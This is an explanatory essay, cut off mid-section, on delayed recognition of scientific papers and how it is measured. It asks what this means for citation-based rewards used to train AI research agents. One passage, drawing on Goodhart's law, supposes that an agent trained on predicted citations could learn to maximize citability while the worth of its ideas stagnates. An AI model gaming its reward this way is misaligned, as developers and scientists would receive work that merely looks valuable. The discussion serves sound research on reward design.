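# Delayed recognition in science as a guide to rewarding AI research agents

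## What is delayed recognition, and why does it bear on rewarding research agents?

Delayed recognition is the pattern in which a scientific paper draws little attention for years after publication and a great deal later. Researchers in bibliometrics, the quantitative study of publications and citations, have long studied it. It matters to them because universities and funders often judge research by the citations it receives in its first few years. It now matters for artificial intelligence too, because developers are training AI systems to do research. The training requires a score for each piece of work a system produces, and at least one group derives that score from citations. If some of the best ideas attract no citations for decades, training on such a score could lead a system to avoid them.

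A standard example is the 1935 *Physical Review* paper by Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen (EPR), who argued that quantum mechanics gives an incomplete account of reality. According to the theory, if two particles interact and then fly apart, a physicist who measures one can predict with certainty the result of the same measurement on the other, however far away it is. EPR concluded that the second particle must have had a definite value all along, which the theory leaves out. Nobody in 1935 knew how to test this. In 1964 John Bell showed that theories of the kind EPR hoped for limit how closely such paired measurements can agree, and that quantum mechanics predicts closer agreement than that limit allows. Stuart Freedman and John Clauser published an experimental test in 1972, and Alain Aspect, Jean Dalibard and Gérard Roger published a stricter one in 1982.

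The citations came later still. In *Citation Statistics From 110 Years of Physical Review*, Redner (2005) counted 36 citations to the EPR paper before 1980 and 456 more by June 2003, or less than one a year for 45 years and then about nineteen a year. His count covers only the *Physical Review* journals; for highly cited papers, the true total is typically three to five times larger. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) date the takeoff in citations to 1994. The EPR paper ranks fourteenth among 22 million papers from all fields on their measure of delayed recognition, the beauty coefficient.

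Physics Today's *Kissed by a prince* (2015) credits the revival to the experiments and the theoretical discussion they made possible, while Redner credits it to the rise of quantum information, a field that uses the EPR effect. The dates fit Redner's explanation somewhat better, since Aspect's experiment was already twelve years old in 1994. Experiments made the argument testable, but physicists seem not to have cited it in large numbers until a field had a use for it.

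### Counting citations fairly

A citation is an entry in one paper's reference list that points to another paper. Citation counts are easy to collect and exist for most scientific publications, but they are a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the one they want. Redner, who analyzed three million citations, calls the count "merely an approximate proxy for scientific quality", because people cite papers for dubious reasons as well as good ones.

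Raw citation counts mislead when papers come from different fields or years. Waltman (2015), in *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators*, puts citation density in biochemistry at about ten times that in mathematics, so a mathematics paper with ten citations has had more impact than a biochemistry paper with 25. Older papers have also had longer to collect citations. The usual remedy is to divide a paper's citations by the average for its field and year. In Waltman's hypothetical example, a field's papers from 2005 average 40 citations and those from 2010 average five. A 2005 paper with 25 citations then scores about 0.6, and a 2010 paper with ten scores 2, where 1 is average.

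The citation window is the number of years after publication over which citations count. Comparing papers from 2005 and 2010 at the end of 2015 means ignoring citations to the older papers after 2010, so that both groups have windows of the same length. A longer window is more accurate but delays the answer. *Dynamic disruption index across citation and cited references windows* (2025) summarizes the common advice as allowing at least three to five years.

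For papers with delayed recognition, the choice of citation window can reverse the ranking. *Is scientific literature subject to a sell-by-date?* (2009) sorts papers by the timing of their citations and recalculates their scores, relative to their fields, over different windows. At three years, the "flashes in the pan", which collect their citations early, score highest, and the delayed papers score lowest, below the average for their fields. As the window lengthens, the first group sinks and the delayed papers climb, and they are still climbing when the data end. Even so, a somewhat longer window would not have helped the EPR paper. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) uses windows of three and ten years, and both would have ended by 1945 for the EPR paper.

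### How a research agent learns from a score

A research agent is an AI system that proposes, carries out or writes up research with some autonomy. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, which generates ideas, writes code, runs experiments, drafts the manuscript and reviews it. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a machine learning workshop whose acceptance rate was 70 percent. By November 2026, OpenAI was reporting that agents complete 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

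Developers can train such an agent by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a procedure gives the attempt a numerical score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. After many rounds, the model does what scored well, which may not be what the developers intended.

Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, describe one such training run in detail. Their agent, Faraday, received a published paper with one figure removed and had an hour to reproduce the figure by experiment. Each training step drew ten of these tasks, and Faraday attempted each of them eight times. Another AI model then had ten minutes to inspect the code and the result. It graded them from 0 to 1 on five criteria, among them whether the experiment really tested what the paper describes. The mean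 of three such gradings was the reward. The training algorithm was a variant of group relative policy optimization, which compares attempts at the same task with each other. In the form that Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, write out, each attempt gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

An attempt that scores 0.7 has a positive advantage when its group averages 0.5, so the model shifts toward it, but the model would shift away from the same attempt if the group averaged 0.8.

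In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from an automatic check that the answer matches the known one or that the program passes its tests. Much of research has no such check, so developers use a reward model, a trained model whose score for an output serves as the reward. Usually, people say which outputs they prefer, and developers train the reward model to reproduce those preferences. The model can then score far more outputs than anyone could read. But human judgments are expensive, which is one reason Tong and colleagues use citations instead.

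They are also noisy. Falck and colleagues asked researchers who held or were working toward doctorates to rank attempts at the same replication task. Agreement between two experts' rankings was only 0.30, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order). The comparison used tasks on which two automatic judges disagreed, so experts probably agree more in ordinary cases. But the experts were only judging how well an attempt reproduced a known result, and judging whether a new idea will matter is surely harder.

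### Training time and recognition time

Faraday's attempts took up to an hour and the grading ten minutes, so the rewards for a step could be ready in little more than an hour if the attempts ran side by side. The run lasted at least 461 steps, or nearly 37,000 graded attempts. The steps have to run in sequence because each starts from the model the previous one produced. If every step had to wait for a three-year citation window, step 461 would end after almost 1,400 years. With a wait of 59 years, the time from the EPR paper to its takeoff, it would end after about 27,000 years.

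Peer review takes months, which is still far too slow, and its verdicts are unreliable. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recounts how NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, on two occasions had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

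A reward based on impact has to be a forecast, because citations accumulate too slowly for training. A developer can train a reward model on older papers and their citation records to estimate how a new idea will fare. But a paper that has yet to be recognized looks like a failure in those records, and the reward model learns to treat it as one.

### Being correct and being worth having

A proof checker establishes that each step of a proof follows from the ones before, and rerunning an experiment shows whether the numbers come out the same. Neither shows whether the result was worth having. A computer can produce endless correct theorems, for example, by adding pairs of large numbers. A paper can also be valuable even when the evidence goes against the view behind it. Experiments went against the picture of the world that Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen favored, and physicists cited EPR even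 more.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, make a similar distinction between crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, and fuzzy ones, such as deciding what a paper implies. Experts reliably agree on what counts as success in a crisp task but may reasonably disagree about a fuzzy one. They argue that human judgment is systematically flawed on some fuzzy tasks, and give the example of the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves. Physicists widely accepted it in the nineteenth century and gave it up only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. A training run ends long before a correction like this could affect it.

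Agents have so far done best on problems whose results can be scored. In 2026, Anthropic described on its Alignment Science Blog agents working on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one. A score of 0 means the stronger model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on the correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days. Anthropic adds that most alignment research can't be graded this way.

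Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on open-ended research. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 in model credits each, and asked the papers' authors to review the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. When earlier AI reviews had criticized the work, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. The sample was only two papers, the reviewers knew that a machine had written them, and the models date from mid-2026. Still, the result fits a general observation in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) that models are typically worse at tasks nobody can verify by experiment or proof, because training depends on reliable feedback.

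A measurable target is not always enough, however. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique to match one that human researchers had recently published. Performance was measurable throughout, but the best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain.

Automatic checks cover conceptual contributions least. These are new ideas, framings, definitions or theories, as distinct from methods, datasets or measurements. The EPR argument is one example. Another is Eugene Garfield's 1955 proposal for an index of scientific citations, which, according to Ke and colleagues, also went almost unnoticed for nearly fifty years. Weak-to-strong supervision is a recent example. Before any agent could raise the score to 0.97, someone had to see that a weak model teaching a strong one was a problem worth studying, and to define the score.

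Good conceptual work also tends to look trivial once someone has done it. *On evaluating conceptual contributions* (Aaronson, Borodin and colleagues, 2008), a statement by ten theoretical computer scientists, warned their field against dismissing such papers as obvious. It suggested asking the critic, "was it obvious to you before reading this article?" A reward model may undervalue such work for the same reason, since it too scores an idea only after reading it.

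Citations show that other researchers found something to use or discuss, which no proof checker can show, and this makes them attractive as a reward for conceptual work. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) models a paper's field-adjusted citation score as its latent scientific value plus an error that averages zero and is unrelated to the value. If the error varies as much as the value does, the score and the value correlate at about 0.7, which would be quite useful for sorting existing papers. But an agent in training searches for whatever raises the score, and a higher error raises it just as well as a higher value. By Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimizes it, so an agent rewarded for citations could become very good at citability, the likelihood that others will cite an idea soon, while the lasting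 worth of its ideas stays the same or falls.

Predicted impact can therefore serve as a reward only if a person or model can tell early on which work will have lasting impact, and if those predictions stay accurate after an agent has spent hundreds of training steps learning to score well on them.

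## How is delayed recognition measured, and how common is it?

Published estimates of delayed recognition range from less than one paper in 10,000 to a third of highly cited physics papers. Most of the gap comes from differing definitions of how long a paper must go unnoticed, how much attention must follow, and whether the share is of all papers or only important ones.

### Definitions with thresholds

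Eugene Garfield, who proposed the Science Citation Index in 1955 and later founded it, first used the term "delayed recognition" in a 1980 essay. Mir and Ausloos (2025), in *Forsaking your own*, recount how he asked readers of his magazine to send in cases and then checked them against the index. One nomination that didn't qualify was a 1963 paper by Arvid Carlsson and Margit Lindqvist on how the drug chlorpromazine acts in the brain. Garfield (1990), in *More Delayed Recognition. Part 2. From Inhibin to Scanning Electron Microscopy*, pointed out that by 1970 other papers were already citing it more than 20 times a year. He couldn't judge the early reception of the first papers on the hormone inhibin, from 1923 and 1932, because the index had no citation data from before 1945.

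The same essay defines delayed recognition as at most ten citations a year at age ten and at least ten times as many at age 20. Garfield's own example is Raymond Ahlquist's 1948 paper on the receptors that respond to adrenaline, which averaged eight citations a year for its first decade and reached 134 in 1967. Garfield words the rule both as a yearly limit and as a total, and Mir and Ausloos read it as ten citations in total over the first decade. Ahlquist's paper had about 80 in that decade, so it fits only the yearly version.

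About 20 of the 750 most-cited papers in the index, or nearly 3 percent, met the definition. Each of the 750 had more than 1,300 citations, so Garfield looked for delay only among papers that eventually became famous.

Glänzel and Garfield (2004), in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, started instead from all of the roughly 450,000 articles in the 1980 index. They looked for papers that were rarely cited at first but had at least 50 citations, or ten times the average for their journal, by 2000. They found 60, or 1.3 per 10,000, and concluded that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years.

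That figure comes from *Better late than never*, a longer study that Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs published the year before, and the figure depends heavily on the cut-offs. The 60 papers had at most one citation in their first three years, although the 2004 article gives the period as five years. Requiring at most two citations in five years leaves only 16 papers. If "highly cited" means at least 100 citations, regardless of the journal, the counts become 77 under the three-year rule and 29 under the five-year rule.

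Some of the 60 are doubtful cases. A German medical paper had no citations by the end of 1982 but 19 by the end of 1984, so it was not neglected for long. A 1980 paper in *Psychological Bulletin* looks delayed only because the Science Citation Index leaves out most psychology journals. The companion index for the social sciences records frequent citations to it from 1981 on.

Anthony van Raan gave the phenomenon its popular name. He called a paper with strongly delayed recognition a sleeping beauty, and the later paper whose citation first draws wide attention to it the prince. Van Raan (2004), in *Sleeping Beauties in science*, described each case along three dimensions:

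- length of sleep, the number of years with few citations
- depth of sleep, the average number of citations a year during that time (at most one for a deep sleep, between one and two for a lighter one)
- intensity of awakening, the number of citations in the four years that follow

He left out self-citations. Of about a million papers from 1988, 48 slept deeply for ten years and then collected more than 20 citations in the next four. The lighter sleep adds another 311. From many such counts, van Raan fitted a formula for the number of sleeping beauties, N:

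N ∝ s^(−2.7) × c_s^(2.5) × c_w^(−6.6)

Here s is the length of sleep, c_s the citations during it and c_w the citations during the awakening. Doubling the required length of sleep reduces the number of cases by a factor of about 6.5, and doubling the required citations during the awakening reduces it by a factor of nearly 100. A small change in the definition can therefore greatly change the number of cases, and van Raan noted that the formula describes a continuous distribution.

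Van Raan's later study of physics, *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), shows the same pattern. He tried 72 combinations of thresholds. Among physics papers with a deep sleep of ten years, 389 averaged at least five citations a year over the following decade. Only 41 averaged ten, seven averaged 20, and none averaged 50.

Garfield's 1980 essay is a good test case, since Mir and Ausloos found that it had gone largely unnoticed. By 1990 it had 21 citations, 16 of them from Garfield. It does not qualify as delayed recognition under his own rules, which count self-citations. Excluding self-citations, it received ten citations in 25 years, then 20 in the four years from 2007. Mir and Ausloos therefore call it a sleeping beauty by van Raan's criteria, although the lowest awakening class he counted in 2004 started at 21 citations.

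### The beauty coefficient

Ke and colleagues designed the beauty coefficient, B, to measure delayed recognition without thresholds for the length of a paper's sleep or the strength of its awakening. It compares the paper's citation history with a straight line.

Let c(t) be the number of citations a paper receives in year t after publication, and let m be the year in which it receives the most. The reference line runs from the citations in the year of publication to the citations in the peak year:

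ℓ(t) = c(0) + [c(m) − c(0)] × t / m

For every year up to the peak, one takes the gap between the line and the actual citations and divides it by the citations in that year, or by 1 if there were none. B is the sum:

B = Σ [ℓ(t) − c(t)] / max(1, c(t)), for t = 0 to m

The division gives full weight to years without citations and reduces the weight of years when the paper was already getting attention. B is zero if citations follow the line or if the peak comes in the year of publication. It is negative if citations are mostly above the line.

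Two invented papers illustrate the effect. Both peak at ten citations in year 4, so they share a reference line that rises by 2.5 citations a year.

| Year | Reference line | Late paper: citations | Late paper: term in B | Steady paper: citations | Steady paper: term in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 | 8 | −0.06 |
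| 4 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Sum | | 10 | **B = 15** | 25 | **B ≈ 0.2** |

The late paper scores far higher even though it has fewer than half the citations. If a paper has no citations before its peak, the sum simplifies to B = c(m) × (m − 1) / 2, so B grows with both the wait and the height of the peak.

The awakening year is the year in which the citation curve lies farthest from the reference line, measured at right angles to it. The distance is:

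d(t) = |[c(m) − c(0)] × t − m × c(t) + m × c(0)| / √([c(m) − c(0)]² + m²)

For the late paper, d is largest in year 3, the last silent year before the citation burst. For the steady paper, years 1 and 3 tie for the largest d, but that value is tiny, so the awakening year isn't meaningful.

### B across 22 million papers

Ke and colleagues computed B for 384,649 papers in the journals of the American Physical Society and 22.4 million papers from all fields in the Web of Science, a citation database, all cited at least once. Herbert Freundlich's 1906 paper on adsorption, the way substances stick to surfaces, has the highest B, 11,600, and awoke in 2002. The EPR paper has a B of 2,258.

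Most papers have a low B, and 99 percent of those in the Web of Science score below about 33. The number of papers falls smoothly as B rises, roughly as a power law. No gap or bump separates sleeping beauties from ordinary papers, so any cut-off is a convention.

To check their physics ranking, they compared it with Redner's twelve "revived classics", which are papers published before 1961 with more than 250 citations and an average citation age above 0.7 times the paper's age. Six of the twelve are among the ten physics papers with the highest B, and the others also score very high.

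Ke and colleagues took the top 0.1 percent of papers by B and sorted them by their journals' subject categories. Branches of physics, chemistry and mathematics dominate. The multidisciplinary category, which includes *Nature* and *Science*, comes third, and surgery, internal medicine and statistics also rank high. Categories are ranked by their share of this top group, so large ones have an advantage. A paper's rank also depends on which journals' citations are counted. Three of the top fifteen papers in the Web of Science appeared in *Physical Review* but aren't near the top when only citations from the physics society's own journals count, presumably because most of their readers came from elsewhere.

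Ke and colleagues tested whether such a spread of values could arise by chance by comparing the physics data with two baselines. The first reshuffled the citations by repeatedly picking two at random and swapping the papers they pointed to, unless a paper would end up citing one from a later year. Every paper kept its total number of citations, and only the timing changed. After the reshuffling, no paper had a B above 30, while in the real data a 1951 paper by Clarence Zener has a B of 1,722.

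The second baseline was preferential attachment, in which papers attract new citations in proportion to those they already have. Ke and colleagues started from the 1897 citation network, added the true number of papers each year, and assigned the new papers' references with a probability proportional to one plus each existing paper's citations. The simulation again produced no high values of B, because older papers keep their lead under this rule. So neither random timing nor preferential attachment explains long delays. Ke and colleagues did not test a more elaborate model by Wang, Song and Barabási, which also allows for ageing and differences in quality.

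### Where the coefficient misleads

Young papers can't yet score high. A year earlier, the late paper in the example would have had no citations and a B of zero. A paper first cited at age ten would need about 500 citations that year to match the EPR paper's B. Ke and colleagues reply that most papers peak early, so their B values are already settled. Of the Web of Science papers with a positive B, 86 percent had seen their yearly citations fall to half their peak or below by the end of the data. About two million had not, and any papers then gaining delayed recognition would be among them.

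B also leaves out everything after the peak. A paper that draws 50 citations in one year and none afterward gets the same score as a paper that draws 50 every year from then on. Citations tend to drop quickly after the peak, whatever the value of B, so a high score is weak evidence of lasting recognition. When two years tie for the peak, the score can also depend on which one is used. Garfield's 1980 essay had 19 citations in both 2018 and 2023, and Mir and Ausloos get a B of about 160 with one peak and 145 with the other.

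A paper can have a high B with very few citations. One that goes uncited for 30 years and then gets three citations in a single year has a B of 43.5, enough for the top 1 percent in the Web of Science data. In *Large-scale analysis of delayed recognition using sleeping beauty and the prince*, Miura, Asatani and Sakata (2021) avoid this problem by considering only papers in the top 5 percent by citations for their field and year. They classify the 1 percent of these with the highest B as sleeping beauties. Among 73 million papers from the Scopus database, they find 36,847 sleeping beauties, each with a B of at least 72.83.

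Comparisons between fields are harder to fix, because B uses raw citation counts. Doubling all of a paper's citations can change its B, although Miura and colleagues chose B partly because they believed it would not. The steady paper above would keep the same B, but the late paper's B would double to 30, because in years without citations the gap below the line is divided by 1, however large the gap is. A delayed paper in a field with many citations therefore gets a higher B than an equally delayed paper in a field with few.

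Bornmann, Ye and Ye (2018), in *Identifying "hot papers" and papers with "delayed recognition" in large-scale datasets*, correct for this from the start. They look for papers whose citations stay below 0.4 times their field's average for the year until shortly before a late peak above 1.6 times that average. They find 315 among 5.4 million papers from 1980 to 1990. However, they follow each paper for only 16 years, and their method reintroduces thresholds. Yadav, Scholz and Pervin (2023), in *Revisiting Sleeping Beauties in Science*, propose another coefficient because they find that existing methods rely on arbitrary thresholds and give inconsistent values.

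### Rare or common?

Glänzel and Garfield call delayed recognition the exception to the rule, while Ke and colleagues call sleeping beauties "far from exceptional". Ke and colleagues give no share of their own, though Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties* takes their study to have raised the estimate at least a hundredfold, from van Raan's 0.01 percent or so. They discuss a top 1 percent, which would be a hundred times van Raan's figure, but any ranking has a top 1 percent, however common delayed recognition is. Likewise, the sleeping beauties of Miura and colleagues make up 5 papers in 10,000 because their definition selects 1 percent of 5 percent of papers.

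Zhao, Korobskiy and Chacko (2021) observe in *Delayed Recognition* that B has no parameters, but its user still has to pick a cut-off. They regard this as a strength, since different questions need different cut-offs. Their results show how much the measured frequency of delay depends on which cases are counted. They looked for delay in pairs of papers that later papers cite together, and found 1,196 cases among 940 million pairs, or about one in a million. Most of the 940 million pairs had hardly ever been cited together. Of the 51,613 pairs with at least 100 joint citations and a peak of 20 or more in a year, 2.3 percent were delayed, close to Garfield's figure for the most-cited papers.

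Recent work mostly uses B. *SciSciNet*, an open dataset for the study of science, includes B values for 52.7 million journal articles. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Delayed Recognition of Novel Ideas*, used this dataset to study 733,648 physics papers from 1892 to 2011 and found significant delays in 33 percent of the highly cited ones. They don't say what value of B counts as significant, and a figure of one third doesn't support their conclusion that most high-impact research faces delay. *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025) treats any positive B as a sign of delayed recognition. Two thirds of the Web of Science papers in the Ke study have a positive B.

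| Source | Papers in the total | What counts as delayed | Cases per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glänzel and colleagues | 450,000 papers from 1980 | at most 2 citations in 5 years, then at least 50 and 10 times the journal average | 0.4 |
| van Raan | 1 million papers from 1988 | at most 1 citation a year for 10 years, then more than 20 in 4 years | 0.5 |
| Bornmann and colleagues | 5.4 million papers from 1980–1990 | far below the field average, then a late peak above it | 0.6 |
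| Glänzel and Garfield | 450,000 papers from 1980 | at most 1 citation in 3 years, then highly cited | 1.3 |
| Garfield | the 750 most-cited papers, 1945–1988 | at most 10 citations a year at age 10, ten times as many at age 20 | about 270 |
| Tao and colleagues | highly cited physics papers | "significant" delay by B | about 3,300 |
| Ke and colleagues | 22.4 million papers with at least one citation | B above zero | about 6,600 |

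The low figures at the top and the high ones at the bottom are compatible. Strongly delayed papers are a tiny fraction of all published papers but a much larger fraction of the important ones, because most papers never become important.

Glänzel and Garfield followed papers for 21 years, but the fifteen papers with the highest B in the Ke study all took at least 46 years to awaken. A 21-year study would have missed all fifteen, so Glänzel and Garfield's count is only a lower bound for papers from 1980.

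It is also unclear whether delays are becoming more common. Qing Ke said in Scientific American's *Some of the Best Science Can Slumber for Years* that they most likely would. Van Raan and Winnink (2019), in *The occurrence of ‘Sleeping Beauty’ publications in medical research*, searched 7.2 million medical papers for a shorter kind of delay, five years with few or no citations followed by five averaging at least five citations a year. The share of medical papers that fit this pattern doubled between the early 1980s and the late 1990s, then stopped rising, and by 2007 was about what it had been twenty years earlier. Van Raan and Winnink suspect that easier access to publications is the reason. Their data can't yet show whether delays of several decades have also become rarer.

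Early citations may identify good researchers even when they miss a good paper, which is the best argument for relying on them. Glänzel and colleagues looked at fifteen of the delayed papers they had found and saw that many of the authors had written other papers that drew citations at the normal speed, so evaluating their whole output would have identified them. But the researcher whose paper introduced fractional Fourier transforms, a mathematical tool, had no other paper with remarkable citations in the 1980s. The argument is also little help in rewarding a research agent, because the reward has to score each piece of work separately.

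## Why do papers go unnoticed, what revives them, and can the revival be foreseen?

A reward that allowed for delayed recognition would have to identify the few neglected ideas that people will later take up. Whether anyone can do this depends on why papers go unnoticed. A careful reader might spot a cause in the paper itself, but nobody can tell from a new paper what another field will need in forty years.

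### Causes of neglect

Some papers go unnoticed until a new tool or material makes them useful. In the 1960s, Osamu Shimomura and colleagues isolated a green fluorescent protein from a jellyfish. For about thirty years it interested few people outside a small field, because nobody could make other animals or plants glow with it. In the 1990s, researchers worked out how to use the protein as a marker in genetic engineering, and the work later earned a Nobel Prize. Takeda and Shiraishi's 1994 theoretical study of flat honeycomb sheets of silicon atoms drew almost no citations for nearly 15 years, until, as van Raan reports, researchers working on graphene took an interest. Graphene is a similar sheet made of carbon, and nobody had isolated it before 2004.

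Some papers go unnoticed because few researchers are working on their topic. In 1992, Tassiulas and Ephremides published a method for scheduling traffic in radio networks whose messages hop from station to station. Van Raan (2017), in *Sleeping beauties cited in patents*, counted the publications on this topic each year and found very few until 2003, when both the publications and the citations to the paper rose sharply. The paper had 533 citations by April 2016. Events outside science can also create interest in a paper. A 2008 paper on how the SARS virus damages the brains of mice had only 26 citations by 2019, according to Miura and colleagues, but the COVID-19 pandemic soon brought the total to 306.

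Other papers go unnoticed because readers can't connect them to anything they already accept. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent called such discoveries premature in a 1972 article in *Scientific American*. The usual example is Gregor Mendel, who inferred from his pea plants in 1866 that parents pass on traits in discrete units, decades before anyone had tied heredity to chromosomes. Biologists took up his work only in 1900. But prematurity may not have been the only cause. *Influence Flowers of Academic Entities* (2019), which uses Mendel as its example, also lists conservatism and errors of judgment among the causes of such delays. And Mendel published in the journal of a provincial natural history society, where many biologists would not have seen his work.

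Even papers by famous authors can be neglected in this way, as the EPR paper was. Ke and colleagues also found that the most delayed physics papers fall into a few topics, and that papers on the same topic have very similar citation histories. So physicists were often neglecting a whole topic, and improving a single paper would not have helped much.

A paper can also be useful mainly to people in a field other than the author's. In 1977, the anthropologist Wayne Zachary published a study of a small club that split in two, which went almost unnoticed for about thirty years. Then Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman used his record of the members' friendships to test a method for finding communities in networks, and the record became a standard test case. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to points, an early account of what statisticians now call principal component analysis,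 went largely unnoticed until 2002.

Scientists may also neglect a paper because they resist its ideas. Such work was called "resisted discoveries" as early as 1961, according to *Sleeping Beauties in Anatomy* (2025). Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents drift, and most geologists rejected the idea until evidence from the sea floor persuaded them in the 1960s. Resisted papers can still collect citations, however, because critics cite what they attack. *Paper-Patent Citation Linkages as Early Signs for Predicting Delayed Recognized Knowledge* (2019) suggests that a sleeping beauty may first draw negative citations, then citations from patents, and only then wide recognition.

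Finally, people may overlook a paper. In 1993, Bonsignore and three colleagues described how to make a group of compounds related to drugs against blood clots. Their topic was already active, unlike that of the radio network paper, and a patent cited their work four years later, but other researchers hardly cited it until 2004. Obscure origins don't seem to be the usual reason for such delays. The 389 physics sleeping beauties in van Raan's 2015 study come from much the same countries as physics papers in general. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology produced 2.8 percent of them, compared with 0.9 percent of all physics papers, though the numbers are small.

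Some delays may be due to chance. *A mathematical theory of citing* simulates scientists who choose their references at random, and one of the simulated papers gets few citations for ten years and then rises steeply, like a sleeping beauty. The simulated papers have no content, so the delay can't be due to a paper being ahead of its time. Chance probably can't explain the longest delays, since Ke and colleagues found no extreme values of the beauty coefficient when they reshuffled real citations. But it could explain many of the milder cases that make up most counts of sleeping beauties.

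Prematurity is the only one of these causes that lies in the idea itself, and even that depends on what else people know at the time. *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* likewise suggests that papers that open new areas of research may need time before others can build on them. Missing tools, missing demand and uses in other fields all depend on later events, while resistance and oversight depend on the readers. A reviewer in 1935 could have seen that nobody knew how to test the EPR argument, but could not have foreseen that Bell would find a way in 1964.

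### What revives a paper

Many sleeping beauties are practical work. Van Raan examined the 389 physics papers and others with the same citation pattern from chemistry and from engineering and computer science, 1,021 in all. He used the field of the journal to decide whether a paper was application-oriented, and classed 53 percent of the physics papers and about 70 percent of the chemistry papers that way. He counted all the engineering and computer science papers as application-oriented by definition.

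These figures don't show that applied papers are especially likely to be delayed, because a large share of all physics is applied. In van Raan's data, applied physics accounts for 13.7 percent of the physics sleeping beauties but 17.2 percent of all physics papers. For general materials science, the shares are 3.9 and 14.7 percent. Mathematical physics, one of the least applied fields, accounts for 7 percent of the sleeping beauties but only 1.3 percent of the papers.

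Patents give more direct evidence of practical use, since they cite scientific papers as well as earlier patents. Van Raan's 2017 study found that patents cite 16 percent of the sleeping beauties in physics, 35 percent in chemistry, and 29 percent in engineering and computer science, against about 4 percent of all papers. Patents also cite 29 percent of the 77,420 papers he found in the same fields and years that became equally well cited without a delay, which is the fair comparison. So the high rates seem to be associated with being highly cited, whether early or late. *Paper-Patent Citation Linkages* partly contradicts this, finding that among papers in *Science* and *Nature*, those recognized late have a stronger and longer technical impact than those recognized promptly.

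Inventors may also be finding these papers sooner than scientists do. Van Raan and Winnink (2017), in *Do younger Sleeping Beauties prefer a technological prince?*, studied papers that went nearly uncited for ten years and that patents later cited. For papers from the early 1990s, the first patent citation came, on average, around the end of those ten years or later, while for papers from around 2000 it came well before the end. For example, a patent cited Lu and Dahn's 2001 study of a metal oxide for sodium-ion batteries after seven years, but no other paper cited it for ten.

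Medicine shows the same trend. Van Raan and Winnink looked at medical papers that slept for five years and had at least one patent citation. About a quarter of those from the 1980s were cited in a patent within five years of publication, compared with 70 to 80 percent of those from the 2000s. Part of this increase must come from the data, because the patent records end in 2016. A paper from 1980 had 36 years to collect a late first citation, while a paper from 2007 had only nine. The recent groups therefore leave out papers that inventors will discover after twenty years, which makes the average wait look shorter.

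It is also unclear how often a patent causes the revival. Birks and Li's 1992 paper on the shape of tapered optical fibers was first cited in a patent after four years, and scientists began citing it heavily seven years after that. Van Raan thinks the patent may have caused this. But the patent that cited Bonsignore's paper had no such effect, and in the radio networks case the first patent came five years after the awakening.

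In computer science, delayed papers usually present a general method that someone later extends or applies. Dey, Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Sleeping beauties in Computer Science*, found 5,086 delayed papers among 178,383 with at least 20 citations. One is a 1973 paper on the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the likeliest sequence of hidden states behind a series of observations. They trace its awakening to a speech recognition tutorial from around 1990. After awakening, most of the delayed papers drew citations from five to seven of the field's 24 subfields, though 77 drew all their citations from a single subfield, mostly natural language and speech, and another 77 drew them from about 20 or more.

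### Can anyone recognize the prince in advance?

The obvious place to look for an early sign of revival is the prince, the paper that draws attention to a neglected one. If princes tended to make unusual connections, for example, one could watch for new papers that make them.

Miura and colleagues tested this on a large scale. For each of their 36,847 sleeping beauties, they considered the citing papers published within five years of its awakening and defined the prince as the one that the sleeping beauty's other citing papers cite most often. This definition relies on later citations, so it can identify a prince only in hindsight. The identification is also uncertain. Of 16 pairs that earlier researchers had described, the method found ten of the sleeping beauties but only four of those ten princes, even though a paper by one of the same authors counted as a match.

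The method is also more reliable at finding papers that accompany an awakening than papers that cause it. It identifies Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2015 survey of deep learning as the prince of 18 sleeping beauties in nine fields. The survey may have introduced some readers to the older work, but the growing popularity of deep learning would have revived much of that work anyway. Likewise, the prince of the SARS paper is a 2020 article on COVID-19, though the pandemic itself caused the revival.

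To measure how unusual a citation was, Miura and colleagues grouped papers into fields according to which papers cite each other, using only the citations made up to the prince's publication year. They then calculated the density of citation, d, from the prince's field to the sleeping beauty's field:

d = citations from the first field to the second / (all citations from the first field × the second field's share of papers)

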